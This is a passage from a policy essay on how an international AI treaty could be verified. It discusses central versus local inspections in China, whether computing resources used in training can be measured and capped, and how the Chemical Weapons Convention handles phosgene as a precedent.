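Even if Beijing joined and meant to comply, provincial officials might not enforce the rules. China often rewards them for growth and investment, and a leading AI company or a large data centre brings both. When China began its campaign against air pollution in 2013, local governments in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their factories. Compliance improved after the central government sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed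 the local authorities.

An AI treaty could similarly make each party's central government responsible for inspections and give international inspectors direct access to declared data centres. China already accepts IAEA inspections at some civilian nuclear sites. Rules based on territory depend on local officials wherever there is a data centre, whereas rules based on chips depend mainly on a few factories and exporters. Local checks can fail in other countries too. For example, American prosecutors say smugglers set up dummy servers for auditors to inspect.

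### Can a treaty count a general-purpose technology?

Dodge and Hochberg object to applying arms control to AI because arms control counts weapons and caps their numbers, while AI is a general-purpose capability. A single model can produce legal briefs, phishing emails and protein designs in one day, "with no inspectable change in inventory". They think computing time, model weights, skilled engineers and electricity are unsuited to inspections or ceilings.

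Dodge and Hochberg are right about use, since counting chips will not show an inspector whether a model is writing briefs or phishing emails, but they are wrong about computing time in training. The United Nations' *verification of frontier ai* (2025) points out that inspectors can measure computing resources through operations per second, memory and the connections between machines, and that only a few companies have the most powerful resources. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on this kind of tracking, because nobody can enforce the strict controls they want on hardware, cloud access and "the chips already in the wild" without knowing where the chips are and who is using them. They could reply that export controls need only slow China down, while a treaty has to prove that China is complying. That difference does make a treaty harder to verify, but not impossible.

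A limit on computation also needs updating as methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the limit using broad tests of ability. If a new model matched an earlier one's scores with a third of the computation, the panel could cut the limit to a third. They warn that such tests are still imprecise, so the limit would need a wide safety margin.

Arms control has handled general-purpose goods before. Phosgene was one of the deadliest gases of the First World War, and industry now uses millions of tonnes of it a year to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans its use as a weapon in any quantity but does not cap industrial production. Plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year must declare it, and inspectors visit some of them.
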